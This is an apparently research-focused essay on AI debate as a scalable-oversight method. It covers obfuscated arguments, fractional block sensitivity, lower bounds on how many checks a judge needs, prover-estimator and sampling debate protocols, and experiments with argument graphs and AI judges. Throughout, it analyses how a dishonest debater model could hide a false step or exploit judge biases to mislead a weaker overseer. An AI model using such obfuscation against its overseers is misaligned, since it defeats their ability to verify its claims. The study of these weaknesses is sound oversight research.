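The two programs describe a game of hide-and-seek. A liar has to make the leaves in some sensitive block false, and chooses block $B$ with probability $w_B/\rho$. The primal constraint ensures that no leaf is false with probability above $1/\rho$. The judge checks one leaf, choosing leaf $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. The dual constraint ensures that this check lands in any block the liar chooses with probability at least $1/\rho$. These bounds match, so $1/\rho$ is the best chance of finding an error that a single check can guarantee.

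In Alice's argument, all 64 steps must be true, so each step is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each of these blocks a weight of 1 satisfies the constraint and totals 64. In the dual, every $t_i$ must be at least 1, so the minimum is also 64. The sensitivity is therefore 64, the maximum for 64 leaves.

A majority vote is much less sensitive to individual errors. Li and colleagues consider a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject correctly support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. At least 17 of the 66 must be wrong before the number in favour falls to 49, short of a majority, so every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. Giving each of the 66 papers a dual weight of $1/17$ satisfies the constraints, for a total of $66/17$, or about 3.9. Spreading weight evenly over all blocks of exactly 17 of these papers gives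 the same total in the original program, so $66/17$ is the exact value.

The margin makes all the difference, as other counts for the same 99 papers show:

| Papers in favour | Errors needed to reverse the result | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

If Alice says 66 papers support a false claim, checking eight of them at random finds at least one error about 92% of the time. In the argument with 64 necessary steps, checking eight steps at random finds an error 12.5% of the time.

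These figures don't depend on how the errors are related, unlike the numerical rules for linked premises. A random check would find one of the 17 faulty papers with probability at least $17/66$ whether they all rely on one bad data set or have nothing in common.

Li and colleagues' definition also covers an argument with several separate and complete lines of support, though they don't discuss this case. Suppose Alice offers three lines with 12, 40 and 64 steps. The lines share no steps, and any one of them would establish $G$ if all its steps were true, so reversing the conclusion requires an error in every line. Grouping the first steps of all three lines, then the second steps, and so on up to the twelfth gives 12 sensitive blocks that don't overlap. Each has a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is at least 12. Giving a dual weight of 1 to each step of the shortest line satisfies the constraints,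 because every sensitive block includes at least one of those steps. The sensitivity is therefore exactly 12, the length of the shortest line.

Adding a fourth line with 12 steps would leave the sensitivity at 12. Two separate proofs normally inspire more confidence than one because we assume that errors arise by chance and would have to coincide. If $G$ is false and every inference is valid, each line must contain an error, but Alice can produce as many such lines as she likes by repeating the construction that hid the false step among 64.

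The majority vote is also a collection of complete lines, since any 50 of the 66 papers are enough. These lines overlap heavily, so a liar needs 17 errors to damage all of them, which is why the sensitivity is 3.9 rather than 50. Redundancy reduces the number of checks when the same evidence can combine in many ways, but adding a separate chain reduces it only if that chain is shorter than the others.

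### A low sensitivity from the wrong rule

A graph and a semantics together act as an aggregator, because they determine how the verdict on $G$ changes when the judge finds a step false. One could compute the sensitivity of that verdict, but it is useful only if the aggregator is correct. Li and colleagues require an aggregator to give the right answer whenever the answers about the subclaims are right.

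DF-QuAD doesn't meet this requirement when linked steps appear as separate supporters. Suppose Bob's objection has strength 0.95, each of Alice's 64 steps has strength 0.98, and the system answers "true" if $G$ is at least 0.5. Even if the judge found 63 steps false, the remaining step would keep $G$ at 0.515. The only sensitive block is the set of all 64 steps, so the sensitivity is 1, and a single check would seem to be enough. But the correct rule requires every step to be true, so its sensitivity is 64.

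Treating the aggregator as beyond dispute also leaves a step unchecked. The claim that a majority of papers settles the matter could be false, and the conclusion depends entirely on it. If the judge has to check this claim too, it becomes one more leaf, and the sensitivity of the vote rises by exactly 1, to about 4.9. The sensitivity of Alice's argument rises from 64 to 127 if the judge also has to check the 63 inferences that combine its claims.

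The sensitivity also counts steps regardless of how hard they are to check. If Alice bundled her 64 steps into eight claims, the sensitivity would fall to 8, but the judge would have to answer eight much harder questions correctly. This number is meaningful only if the judge can check each leaf as Alice wrote it.

### A minimum number of checks

With the best sampling plan, one check finds an error with probability at least $1/\rho$. Li and colleagues proved that a judge with several checks can't do much better, even with a lot of help. They treat the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker, and they let Alice say anything. The checker sees the whole argument tree and makes at most $m$ checks, each of which it can choose based on earlier results, before accepting or rejecting the conclusion.

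Let $\rho$ be the sensitivity of the whole tree, from the leaves to the conclusion. For every such checker, there is a set of errors that reverses the conclusion and satisfies

$$\big|\,P(\text{accept without the errors}) - P(\text{accept with the errors})\,\big| \leq \frac{m}{\rho}.$$

To prove this, suppose the checker runs on a tree with 64 true steps. It makes at most eight checks, so its probabilities of checking each step add up to at most 8, and at least one step has a probability of $1/8$ or less. Now suppose that step is false, which makes the conclusion false. With the same random choices, the checker behaves as before unless it checks that step, so its verdict changes with probability at most $1/8$.

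For other trees, the proof uses sensitive blocks instead of single steps. If a block is picked at random with probability proportional to its weight $w_B$, it contains any given leaf with probability at most $1/\rho$. The probability that the checker checks a leaf in the block is then at most $m/\rho$ on average, so it is at most $m/\rho$ for some block. Reversing the leaves in that block completes the proof.

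Alice can exploit this without knowing the judge's plan, because a block chosen at random gives the same bound on average. In the 64-step argument, she doesn't have to choose, because the propositions that nobody can settle determine the block at random.

With eight checks and a sensitivity of 64, a judge who accepts the honest argument 95% of the time must accept some dishonest version at least 82.5% of the time, because the two probabilities differ by at most 12.5 percentage points. To be right at least 90% of the time in both cases, the judge needs at least 52 checks. Checking 58 random steps and rejecting $G$ only if one is false would be enough. For a vote with 66 of 99 papers in favour, the same calculation gives a minimum of four checks.

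Sensitivity multiplies from one level of a tree to the next. If every claim has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ to its own subclaims, a tree with $d$ levels has a sensitivity of at least $\rho^d$. Alice's argument splits each claim into two necessary subclaims over six rounds, so its sensitivity is $2^6 = 64$. With thirty rounds, it would be more than a billion. If each claim instead rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 subclaims, a tree with two levels has 9,801 leaves but a sensitivity of only about 15.

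Computing a semantics uses no checks, so it can't lower this minimum. The proof puts no limit on computation, so the checker can work out the grounded extension, every preferred extension, all the DF-QuAD strengths and every ranking before it queries the judge. All of these are functions of the tree, which looks the same with and without the errors. If $m = 0$, the bound is also 0, meaning that an honest and a dishonest debate with the same graph get the same verdict.

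### How far the result reaches

The theorem assumes that the checker can learn whether a leaf is true only by asking the judge. Li and colleagues call this black-box access to human judgment, and note that all earlier theoretical work on debate made it too. The assumption fits a step that neither debater can evaluate. It doesn't fit RSA-2048, because a computer powerful enough to factor the number could find Alice's false claim without asking the judge. Similarly, anyone who could work out whether her six propositions are true could find the error in her 64-step argument directly. Obfuscation is a problem for debaters with limited computing power, whereas the theorem limits the checker's information about the leaves to the judge's answers.

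The clearest way around the bound is to have a machine verify steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that future protocols could require debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every line of a proof, and use debate for less exact claims. One bad line can ruin a Lean proof, just as one bad step can ruin Alice's argument, but the judge doesn't have to check any of the lines, however long the proof is. The judge still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim under debate. Most steps in an argument about whether a drug is safe or a policy is wise have no formal version.

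Structure in the judge's answers would also help. Li and colleagues point to 2026 work by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi on answers that follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so an error can't stay confined to a single leaf. Classical results on interactive proofs similarly rely on the inner workings of a computation. Li and colleagues think it implausible that this would work for people, because it would require something like the source code of human judgment. An AI judge does have code, so such methods might work on its answers, but they would only establish what the judge would answer, which could still be wrong.

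The bound can also fail when the judge asks questions outside Alice's tree. The proof changes the leaves in one block and keeps the answers to all other questions fixed, but in reality those answers may be connected to the leaves. The theorem covers only the difficulty of verifying Alice's argument, so it doesn't apply to a judge who can check a short argument of Bob's against $G$ instead.

Fewer checks can be enough when the leaves are related. Li and colleagues assume that all the leaf questions are different, and point out that if every leaf is the same question, one check settles them all. If Alice's 64 steps used eight lemmas eight times each, the sensitivity would be 8. Eight checks would also be enough if the judge knew that the steps fell into eight groups of eight, with each group true or false as a whole. A graph can help by representing a shared assumption as a single node linked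 to everything that depends on it. But someone has to notice the shared assumption first, and a dishonest Alice has no reason to point it out.

Unlike Li and colleagues' trees, argument graphs can also contain cycles, as when two arguments attack each other. The rule that sensitivities multiply from level to level needs a tree, but the lower bound doesn't, because its proof requires only that the conclusion be a yes-or-no function of the leaves. For a graph with cycles, that function can be whether grounded semantics accepts $G$ once the judge's findings are in the graph, with an undecided $G$ counted as not accepted. The same lower bound then applies, using this function's fractional block sensitivity.

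The limit $m$ covers checks by Bob as well as by the judge. Li and colleagues observe that doubly-efficient debate, the earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, would need only one question to the judge, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree. That is feasible with 64 leaves but not with a billion.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the judge answers every check correctly. A judge who checks every step of a sound 64-step argument, and wrongly rejects each true step with an independent 1% chance, would find a supposed error about 47% of the time. So even a judge with time for all 64 checks can't rely on the result. Li and colleagues say one should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on every piece of evidence when each piece depends on fuzzy human judgment.

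### What the graph can supply, and at what cost

A correct graph gives the judge two useful things before the first check. One is the sensitivity of the conclusion, which is low for both kinds of argument that Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could trust, small ones and robust ones. A judge with time for eight checks can see that they would provide little evidence if the sensitivity is 64, and can ask Alice for a more robust argument. Li and colleagues make such a demand a rule of their debate protocol. The sensitivity is the same for an honest and a dishonest argument of the same form, so it measures how informative the checks are but is no evidence about $G$.

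The other is the shortest complete line of support. If Alice gives lines of 12, 40 and 64 steps, the judge can check the 12-step line and ignore the other 104 steps. If all 12 steps are true and the inference is valid, $G$ is true. If one is false, only that line fails, and the judge has to decide whether to check the 40-step line.

On a tree, both are easy to compute as long as each claim has only a few subclaims. To find the shortest line, one works up from the leaves, adding the lengths where a claim needs all its subclaims and taking the smallest where any one is enough. For the sensitivity, one solves a small linear program at each claim and combines the results. If the same rule applies at every level, nobody has to write out all the leaves. A judge who knows that Alice always splits a claim into two necessary subclaims can calculate that the shortest line in a thirty-round debate has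 length $2^{30}$ without seeing the tree.

The linear programs grow quickly when a claim has many subclaims. With 64 necessary steps, every non-empty set of steps is a sensitive block, so there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ blocks, though only the 64 single-step blocks matter. In the vote with 66 of 99 papers in favour, there are more than $10^{15}$ sensitive blocks of the smallest size. These examples are easy to solve only because they are symmetrical, which real evidence rarely is.

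Shared steps make the shortest line hard to find. Suppose $G$ depends on 20 measurements being accurate, and each calibration certificate covers several of them. The shortest line is the smallest set of certificates that covers all 20. Finding it is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Computing which uncertain parts of a graph are still relevant is also hard in general. According to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024), under grounded semantics it is coNP-complete to decide whether an argument will be accepted however the uncertain parts turn out, and NP-complete to decide whether a particular part is still relevant to its acceptance. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) establishes the exact complexity of a related problem, deciding which parts matter to whether a whole set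 of arguments is an extension, for all the common semantics except grounded. Kampik and colleagues note that gradual semantics take only linear time on graphs without cycles. So the strengths are easy to compute on a large graph but don't help to find the false step, while working out what is worth checking can take a lot of computation.

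## Can the honest side win without finding the false step?

Eight checks have a one-in-eight chance of finding the false step among Alice's 64, and no computation on the graph improves those odds. But the rules of a debate can change what Bob has to do to win and which arguments Alice may use. Under the rules Barnes and Christiano tested, Bob had to point to the flaw. Later protocols make the flaw easier to find, let Bob express uncertainty about where it is, or forbid arguments that a single flaw could ruin.

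### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 design by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice must write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The simplest version uses cross-examination.

1. Alice writes a complete record of her reasoning, step by step.
2. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the earlier steps it relies on.
3. The judge reads only those steps and checks the one Bob named. If it is right, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

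Honest Bob wins here by finding the false step. He redoes Alice's work from the beginning until he reaches a line that doesn't follow. If the record has $T$ steps, both debaters do work proportional to $T \log T$, and the judge answers a fixed number of questions however long the record is.

These rules stop Alice from arguing that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out possible factors, because she would need more than $10^{308}$ lines. They also stop her from hiding one false step among 64, if Bob can predict how the judge would rule on each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters can do this, but concede that this may overstate their abilities. However, Alice also loses when she knows a true answer but the complete argument for it is too long to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether some intermediate design could give the honest side an efficient strategy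 without a written record of manageable length.

Debate takes more work when human judges disagree. In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. She says a rater would call a particular study flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

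Small errors in such probabilities can add up over a long argument. The guarantee therefore depends on a number $K$. If no single judgment's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most $K$ times that amount. The number of questions for the judge grows with $K^2$. If an argument needs 64 uncertain judgments to come out right, $K$ can be as high as 64, which makes $K^2$ 4,096. So a conclusion that depends on every step takes many questions to defend, even when Bob can find the disputed step. The constants in the proof are also far from practical, requiring about 20 million samples of human judgment even for $K = 1$.

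An argument graph would help a little with the second step of the protocol, because the links into a node show which earlier steps the judge has to read. A semantics wouldn't add anything. Grounded semantics rejects Alice's argument once the judge finds a necessary step false, but by then she has already lost under the rules of the debate.

### Giving probabilities instead of naming a step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in June 2025 and revised in July 2026, describes a debate in which Bob doesn't have to choose a step. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns them probabilities.

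1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the results for the subclaims before it.
4. A trusted source of randomness draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities, and the aggregator combines the results into a result for the claim. Alice gains if the result departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it departs the other way.
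5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. In the last round, the judge rules on the claim, and the ruling replaces the random draw.

With $k$ rounds left, Alice receives $r^k \cdot a \cdot (z - p)$. $p$ is Bob's probability, and $z$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Alice's accusation $a$ is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Because $r$ is less than 1, later rounds count more. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

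Suppose Alice falsely claims $G$ and presents all 64 steps in one round. Both debaters know that exactly one step is false, but neither knows which. Bob gives $G$ a probability of 0. He gives the steps conditional probabilities of 63/64, 62/63 and so on down to 0, which Barnes and Christiano's rules also allowed. The random draws then always contain exactly one false step, so $G$ comes out false, as Bob predicted, and Alice earns nothing in that round.

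She now picks a step. Bob's overall probability for any one step is 63/64. If Alice says that this is too low, she gains 1/64 if the step is true and loses 63/64 if it is false. On average she gets

$$\frac{63}{64} \times \frac{1}{64} - \frac{1}{64} \times \frac{63}{64} = 0.$$

If she says "too high", the signs reverse and the average is still 0. The same holds for any $q$ when Bob gives each subclaim a $1/q$ chance of being false. Bob doesn't have to locate the false step, because Alice earns money only if she can locate it better than he can.

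Whether the honest side can win without finding the false step depends on whether Bob knows what Alice knows. A reader commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a forum summary of the first version, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes similar debaters, such as two copies of one model, and that a stronger Alice could use arguments Bob can't defend against.

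### What the theorems guarantee

For arguments with less symmetry than the 64 steps, the proof constructs Bob's probabilities gradually. It starts by giving every pattern of true and false subclaims the same probability. If Alice has a way to tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, the procedure shifts them slightly to remove that advantage, and repeats until only a tiny advantage is left. Nobody can run this procedure, because each shift requires the true answers. But it ends after a limited number of shifts, which proves that a fairly small Bob exists, though training would still have to find him.

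Bob stores a probability for each of the $2^q$ patterns of $q$ subclaims, so the number he stores grows exponentially with $q$. The bound on Bob's size in the July 2026 proof contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten and about $6 \times 10^{57}$ for 64. An argument graph might let Bob store fewer probabilities by showing which subclaims depend on one another. This is a conjecture, and it would require that a dishonest Alice couldn't draw the graph to her advantage.

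The main theorem has two halves. Let $d$ be the number of levels and $\rho$ a limit on how strongly errors in the subclaims can affect the claim above them. Completeness concerns an honest Alice who can answer all her subclaims and whose decomposition respects the limit. She receives at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. Soundness says that for any Alice, there is a Bob who can hold her average payoff to

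$$\frac{\text{share of questions she answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

The error $\eta$ can be as small as one likes, but Bob's size grows with $1/\eta^2$.

For example, with $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, an honest Alice receives at least 1/256, while an Alice who lies about half the questions receives at most 1/512 plus $\eta$. These bounds separate the two cases only if $\eta$ is below 1/512, which makes $1/\eta^2$ more than 262,000. The guarantee also covers only averages over many questions. It gives Alice a reason to be honest during training, but doesn't let a judge determine whether her answer to a particular question is true.

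Systematic errors by the judge are another problem. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Charlie Steiner imagined judges who always find claims with positive sentiment probable. Alice could then word her subclaims so that the judge's opinions conflict, and gain an advantage whether Bob agreed with the judge or stayed consistent. Irving agreed that this is a big issue and said some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of systematic error.

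### The stability condition and its correction

The limit $\rho$ is there because a dishonest Bob can attack a true answer with the same numbers an honest Bob uses against a false one. Suppose $G$ and all 64 steps are true, Alice again presents the steps in one round, and $r = 1/4$. If Bob honestly gives $G$ a probability of 1, Alice collects $r^2 = 1/16$ at the start and nothing afterwards. If he lies and gives $G$ a probability of 0 and each step 63/64, she collects only 1/64, when the judge confirms a step in the last round. Lying therefore saves Bob money. Setting $r$ to 1/64 would remove his incentive to lie, but it would also cut honest Alice's payment to 1/4,096.

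In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example of stability, if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. A majority vote seems to behave this way. If a claim is true when at least two of its three subclaims are, and each subclaim independently has a 10% chance of being false, the claim has only a 2.8% chance of being false.

But Bob doesn't have to treat errors as independent. He can say that each of the three pairs of subclaims has a 5% chance of being false together, and that otherwise all three subclaims are true. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so its overall chance of being false is still 10%, but the claim now has a 15% chance of being false. The preprint's definition of stability didn't cover this case, because it allowed only slight shifts in each conditional probability, whatever the earlier results were. Here, the second subclaim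 has a 50% chance of being false if the first is false.

The July 2026 version instead limits the overall probability of error in each subclaim and allows any pattern of joint errors. The largest possible ratio of the claim's error to its subclaims' error is then exactly the fractional block sensitivity, which is $15/10 = 1.5$ in the vote above. The ratio is never below 1 if some set of errors can reverse the claim, so the original hope that errors would shrink at every level fails in the worst case. The corrected theorem allows errors to grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each level and raises the payments by the same factor.

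### Sampling a subclaim

Li and colleagues keep the same condition in their own protocol but drop the probabilities and the payments.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true and which are false. If the aggregator doesn't turn these values into her answer, she loses.
3. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity at the values she gave. If it exceeds the agreed limit $\rho$, she loses.
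4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights from the linear program, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
5. After $d$ rounds, the judge rules on the last subclaim. Alice wins if the ruling matches the value she gave it.

If Alice's answer is wrong, some of her values must be wrong, and correcting them would reverse the aggregator's result. The subclaims with wrong values form a sensitive block, and Bob's weights make him pick a subclaim from any such block with probability at least $1/\rho$. The same reasoning applies to the subclaim he picks, so Alice loses with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. Bob needs to understand only the structure of her argument and never has to judge whether any of her values is correct. Anyone can repeat his calculation, so he can't falsely accuse her of exceeding the limit.

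Suppose each claim rests on a majority of 99 subclaims and Alice says that 66 are true, which gives a sensitivity just under 4. With three levels, the tree has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ leaves, and one run catches a lie with probability at least $1/4^3 = 1/64$. At that rate, 191 runs are enough to catch her at least 95% of the time.

| Method | What Alice writes | What Bob does | Questions for the judge |
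|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspection | 970,299 leaves | Nothing | 970,299 |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 970,299 leaves | Works through every leaf | 1 |
| Sampling, 191 runs | At most 56,727 subclaims | Samples 573 times | 191 |

Prover-estimator debate isn't in the table because its exponential factor would be $2^{297}$ with 99 subclaims. This limitation matters because votes with many voters are an obvious way to make an argument robust. Li and colleagues also prove a stronger kind of guarantee: honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and this holds for every question instead of on average. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays, so Brown-Cohen and Irving recommend training for an equilibrium in which Alice commits first.

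An honest Alice wins every run if the judge never errs. If the judge errs on 1% of questions, she would lose at least one of 191 runs about 85% of the time. The judge would have to tolerate some losses and need many more runs to distinguish her from a liar.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, includes a protocol with a single prover and no Bob. It works for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the judge's answers are wrong. Li and colleagues point out that this is a special case of low sensitivity in which every answer gets the same weight. In the vote with 66 of 99 papers in favour, equal weights on all 99 give a bound of $99/17 \approx 5.8$. Spreading the weight equally over only the 66 papers that Alice counts in favour lowers the bound to 3.9, because errors on the other 33 could only add to her majority.

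### True arguments that lose

Alice's 64-step argument just fits within a sensitivity limit of 4 and three levels, because she can split each claim into four necessary subclaims and $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$. A lie then survives each run with probability 63/64, so the judge again needs 191 runs, which takes about three times as many questions as checking all 64 steps once.

No arrangement can fit 65 necessary steps, so Alice loses if she lists them honestly, whether they are true or false. A larger limit or more levels would allow her argument, but the number of runs would grow with the argument's length. Prover-estimator debate has the same restriction because it has the same condition.

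In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post. She had always regarded obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it also needs to accept honest arguments that look the same. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, asked whether the result shouldn't still change people's views, since it shows that a dishonest Alice needn't profit from obfuscation.

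How much is lost depends on how many true answers have a sturdier argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved in their first version that one exists when enough independent evidence supports each basic claim, but asked whether a judge given three pieces of evidence could tell that they were independent. Barnes granted that the honest debaters in her experiments might have found sturdier arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that recognises when debaters would quickly know which part of an argument was flawed, if any were. It could accept long, fragile arguments whose parts the debaters understand well. None of the three protocols here does this unless Alice writes out every step.

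### A semantics as the agreed aggregator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that its protocol lacks the exchange of arguments and counterarguments from the 2018 proposal, and expresses the hope that later work can combine the two. An argumentation semantics would be one way to combine them. The sampling protocol needs an aggregator that both debaters accept in advance. Li and colleagues discuss two examples, "all the subclaims are true" and a majority vote, and a semantics could be used instead. Alice would split her claim into a graph, with the subclaims as its unattacked arguments, and the semantics would compute the status of the claim from the values she gave them. Li and colleagues do not propose this, but it is an inference from their definition, which allows any simple rule that meets its conditions.

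The aggregator has to return yes or no for every combination of values, so it can't return "undecided". The simplest solution is to ban cycles of attacks. Without cycles, grounded semantics puts every argument in or out, and preferred semantics gives the same result, so the debaters can use whichever takes less computation. Grounded semantics takes little computation even when there are cycles, because each round either adds at least one argument or is the last. Preferred semantics can take a lot. A graph made of 64 separate Nixon disputes has $2^{64}$ preferred extensions, and deciding whether any preferred extension contains a given argument is NP-complete.

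The aggregator must also be correct, and a semantics alone can't guarantee that. In the holiday debate, Alice could draw a graph that includes Alaska, Bali and the late passport but leaves out the expedited service. Every subclaim in her graph could be true, and the verdict would still be wrong. Bob should therefore be able to add arguments before Alice gives her values, although this won't help if neither side has thought of the missing argument. Li and colleagues let the aggregator reject a decomposition that is hard to verify, so the rules could require graphs that a judge can easily see are complete.

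DF-QuAD would mislead Bob in this protocol. It gives Alice's 64 linked steps a sensitivity of 1, so the theorem would imply that he catches a lie in every run, but the actual probability is 1/64.

For grounded semantics, Bob can compute the sensitivity without solving a large linear program if the graph is a tree in which each subclaim appears once. He works upwards from the subclaims, which each have a sensitivity of 1. An accepted argument stops being accepted if any of its attackers becomes accepted, so its sensitivity is the sum of theirs. A rejected argument becomes accepted only if all its accepted attackers stop being accepted, so its sensitivity is the smallest of theirs. Suppose ten objections attack Alice's claim and she has three separate replies to each. Every objection then has a sensitivity of 1, and her claim has a sensitivity of 10. She would lose under a limit of 4, even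 though she has answered every objection three times.

Grounded semantics is also an awkward way to express a vote. A graph with one argument for each group of 50 papers out of 99 would need about $5 \times 10^{28}$ arguments. A graph that counts the papers as a circuit does would need only about a thousand, but most of them would be intermediate counting steps that no debater would put forward. Quadratic Energy, the gradual rule that adds supporters and subtracts attackers, can express the vote directly. Each of 99 supporters has a strength of 1 if its paper holds up and 0 if it doesn't, and 49 permanent attackers each have a strength of 1. With a base score of 0.5, the claim ends above 0.5 exactly when at least 50 papers hold up, and its sensitivity with 66 in favour is 3.9. The judge would still have to agree that counting papers settles the question, and counting can't settle a claim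 that needs all 64 of Alice's steps.

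## What have experiments with argument graphs and AI judges shown?

Researchers don't yet seem to have used a semantics as the aggregator in a recursive debate. They have used language models to build argument graphs for factual claims, exam questions and transcripts of human debates, and compared the verdicts computed from these graphs with those of a model that reads the same material and answers directly. Computing the verdict makes AI judges agree with each other much more often and sometimes makes their answers a few points more accurate. None of the studies tested a semantics on a long argument in which every step was necessary and one was false.

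### The case for computing a verdict

Supporters of these systems argue that people can inspect a computed verdict. Ng and colleagues give the example of a true claim about how many Americans go to college. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, weighed several considerations in prose, decided that the claim had no definitive basis and called it false. MArgE used the same model only to score arguments from three smaller models and gave the claim a strength of 0.837. Someone who disagrees with that number can trace it to particular arguments and scores. The prose explanation is harder to dispute, because a language model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

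A graph may also reduce the influence of rhetoric on the judge. A judge who reads a whole debate can respond to length, tone or confidence, as the judge did in Brown-Cohen and Kenton's training experiments. With a graph, the judge answers only narrow questions, such as how strongly one argument contradicts another, and a fixed rule combines the answers.

*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges agree more when they answer only narrow questions. Five language models wrote 7,000 arguments for 300 debates on 50 motions, and six other models judged them in two ways. In the first, each judge read a debate and ranked its arguments from strongest to weakest. In the second, the judge rated how strongly each argument attacked each of the others, and the GRASP rule turned these ratings into a ranking.

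When the judges ranked arguments directly, any two of them disagreed on average about the order of a third of all pairs of arguments, compared with 19% when they used GRASP. One argument for requiring search warrants came anywhere from 5th to 20th out of 20 in the direct rankings, while with GRASP five judges put it first and the other put it second. Explaining to the judges what kind of strength to look for, instead of using GRASP, raised agreement slightly in one type of debate and almost eliminated it in the other.

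### What the judges agreed about

To see what GRASP measures, let $W_{ij}$ be the rating, from 0 to 1, for how strongly argument $i$ attacks argument $j$. Let $D_{kj}$ measure how strongly argument $k$ attacks the attackers of $j$, which is $\sum_i W_{ki}W_{ij}$. With the default settings, the final strengths satisfy

$$s_j = \frac{1 + 0.6\sum_k D_{kj}\,s_k}{1 + \sum_i W_{ij}\,s_i}.$$

In the Ralph example, the vacation attacks the Mother's Day visit, and the visit attacks the fishing trip. If both attacks have a rating of 1, the vacation has a strength of 1, the visit has $1/2$, and the fishing trip has $1.6/1.5 \approx 1.07$. An argument that is attacked but defended can therefore rank above an unattacked one.

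Misra and colleagues say the scores measure structural sufficiency, not truth. Structural sufficiency is how well an argument withstands only the attacks included in the graph, and an argument with no attackers counts as sufficient by default. The scores also had little to do with how convincing people found the arguments.

Alice's 64 steps and Bob's claim that $G$ is false are inconsistent only when all 65 statements are taken together. No two of them contradict each other, so a perfect judge would rate the attack between any pair as 0, and every step would have a strength of 1, including the false one. $G$ and Bob's claim do contradict each other and would tie at about 0.82. Even if all six judges agreed on this ranking, it would not show which side is right.

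Some of the agreement probably comes from averaging. A ranking of 20 arguments combines 380 ratings, so one unusual rating has little effect. The agreement might not carry over to grounded semantics, which needs a yes or a no for each attack. When Misra and colleagues kept only the attacks rated above 0.6 in a debate about technology monopolies, the six judges' graphs were visibly different.

### Accuracy on factual claims

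Ng and colleagues tested MArgE on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim needs medical knowledge. MArgE builds on ArgLLM, an earlier system by Gabriel Freedman and others. In ArgLLM, a single model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, scores both, and applies a gradual semantics. The percentages below are shares of claims judged correctly.

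| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| MArgE, GPT-4o-mini also rates the claim | 83.7 | 80.4 | 73.3 |

MArgE also did better than a majority vote of three ArgLLM systems that wrote and scored arguments the same way. But the largest improvement, about 13 points on average, came from letting GPT-4o-mini rate the claim before the semantics ran. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the strongest model's opinion. In AI debate, the judge is supposed to be weaker than the debaters, and the judge's own opinion of the claim isn't reliable enough against an obfuscated argument.

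Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with a conventional debate in which one small model defended the true answer, another argued against it, and GPT-4o-mini judged. The judge's accuracy depended heavily on which model defended the truth. On TruthfulClaim, the judge was right 84% of the time when Llama defended the truth against Phi, and 59% of the time in one of the set-ups with the roles reversed. In 30 of the 36 combinations of debaters and claim sets, GPT-4o-mini was less accurate after reading the debate than alone.

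MArgE's results varied much less, but the comparison isn't quite fair to debate. The models in MArgE were free to argue for or against a claim, so no opponent was assigned to defend the false answer. Ng and colleagues suggest that their scorer would give such an opponent's arguments lower scores, but leave the question for future work.

Freedman and colleagues went further and trained the models to work with the semantics. Their system is built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It answers "false" if DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of up to one third, "true" from two thirds and "uncertain" in between. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, they could compare the final strength with the correct verdict and work backwards to adjust the scores.

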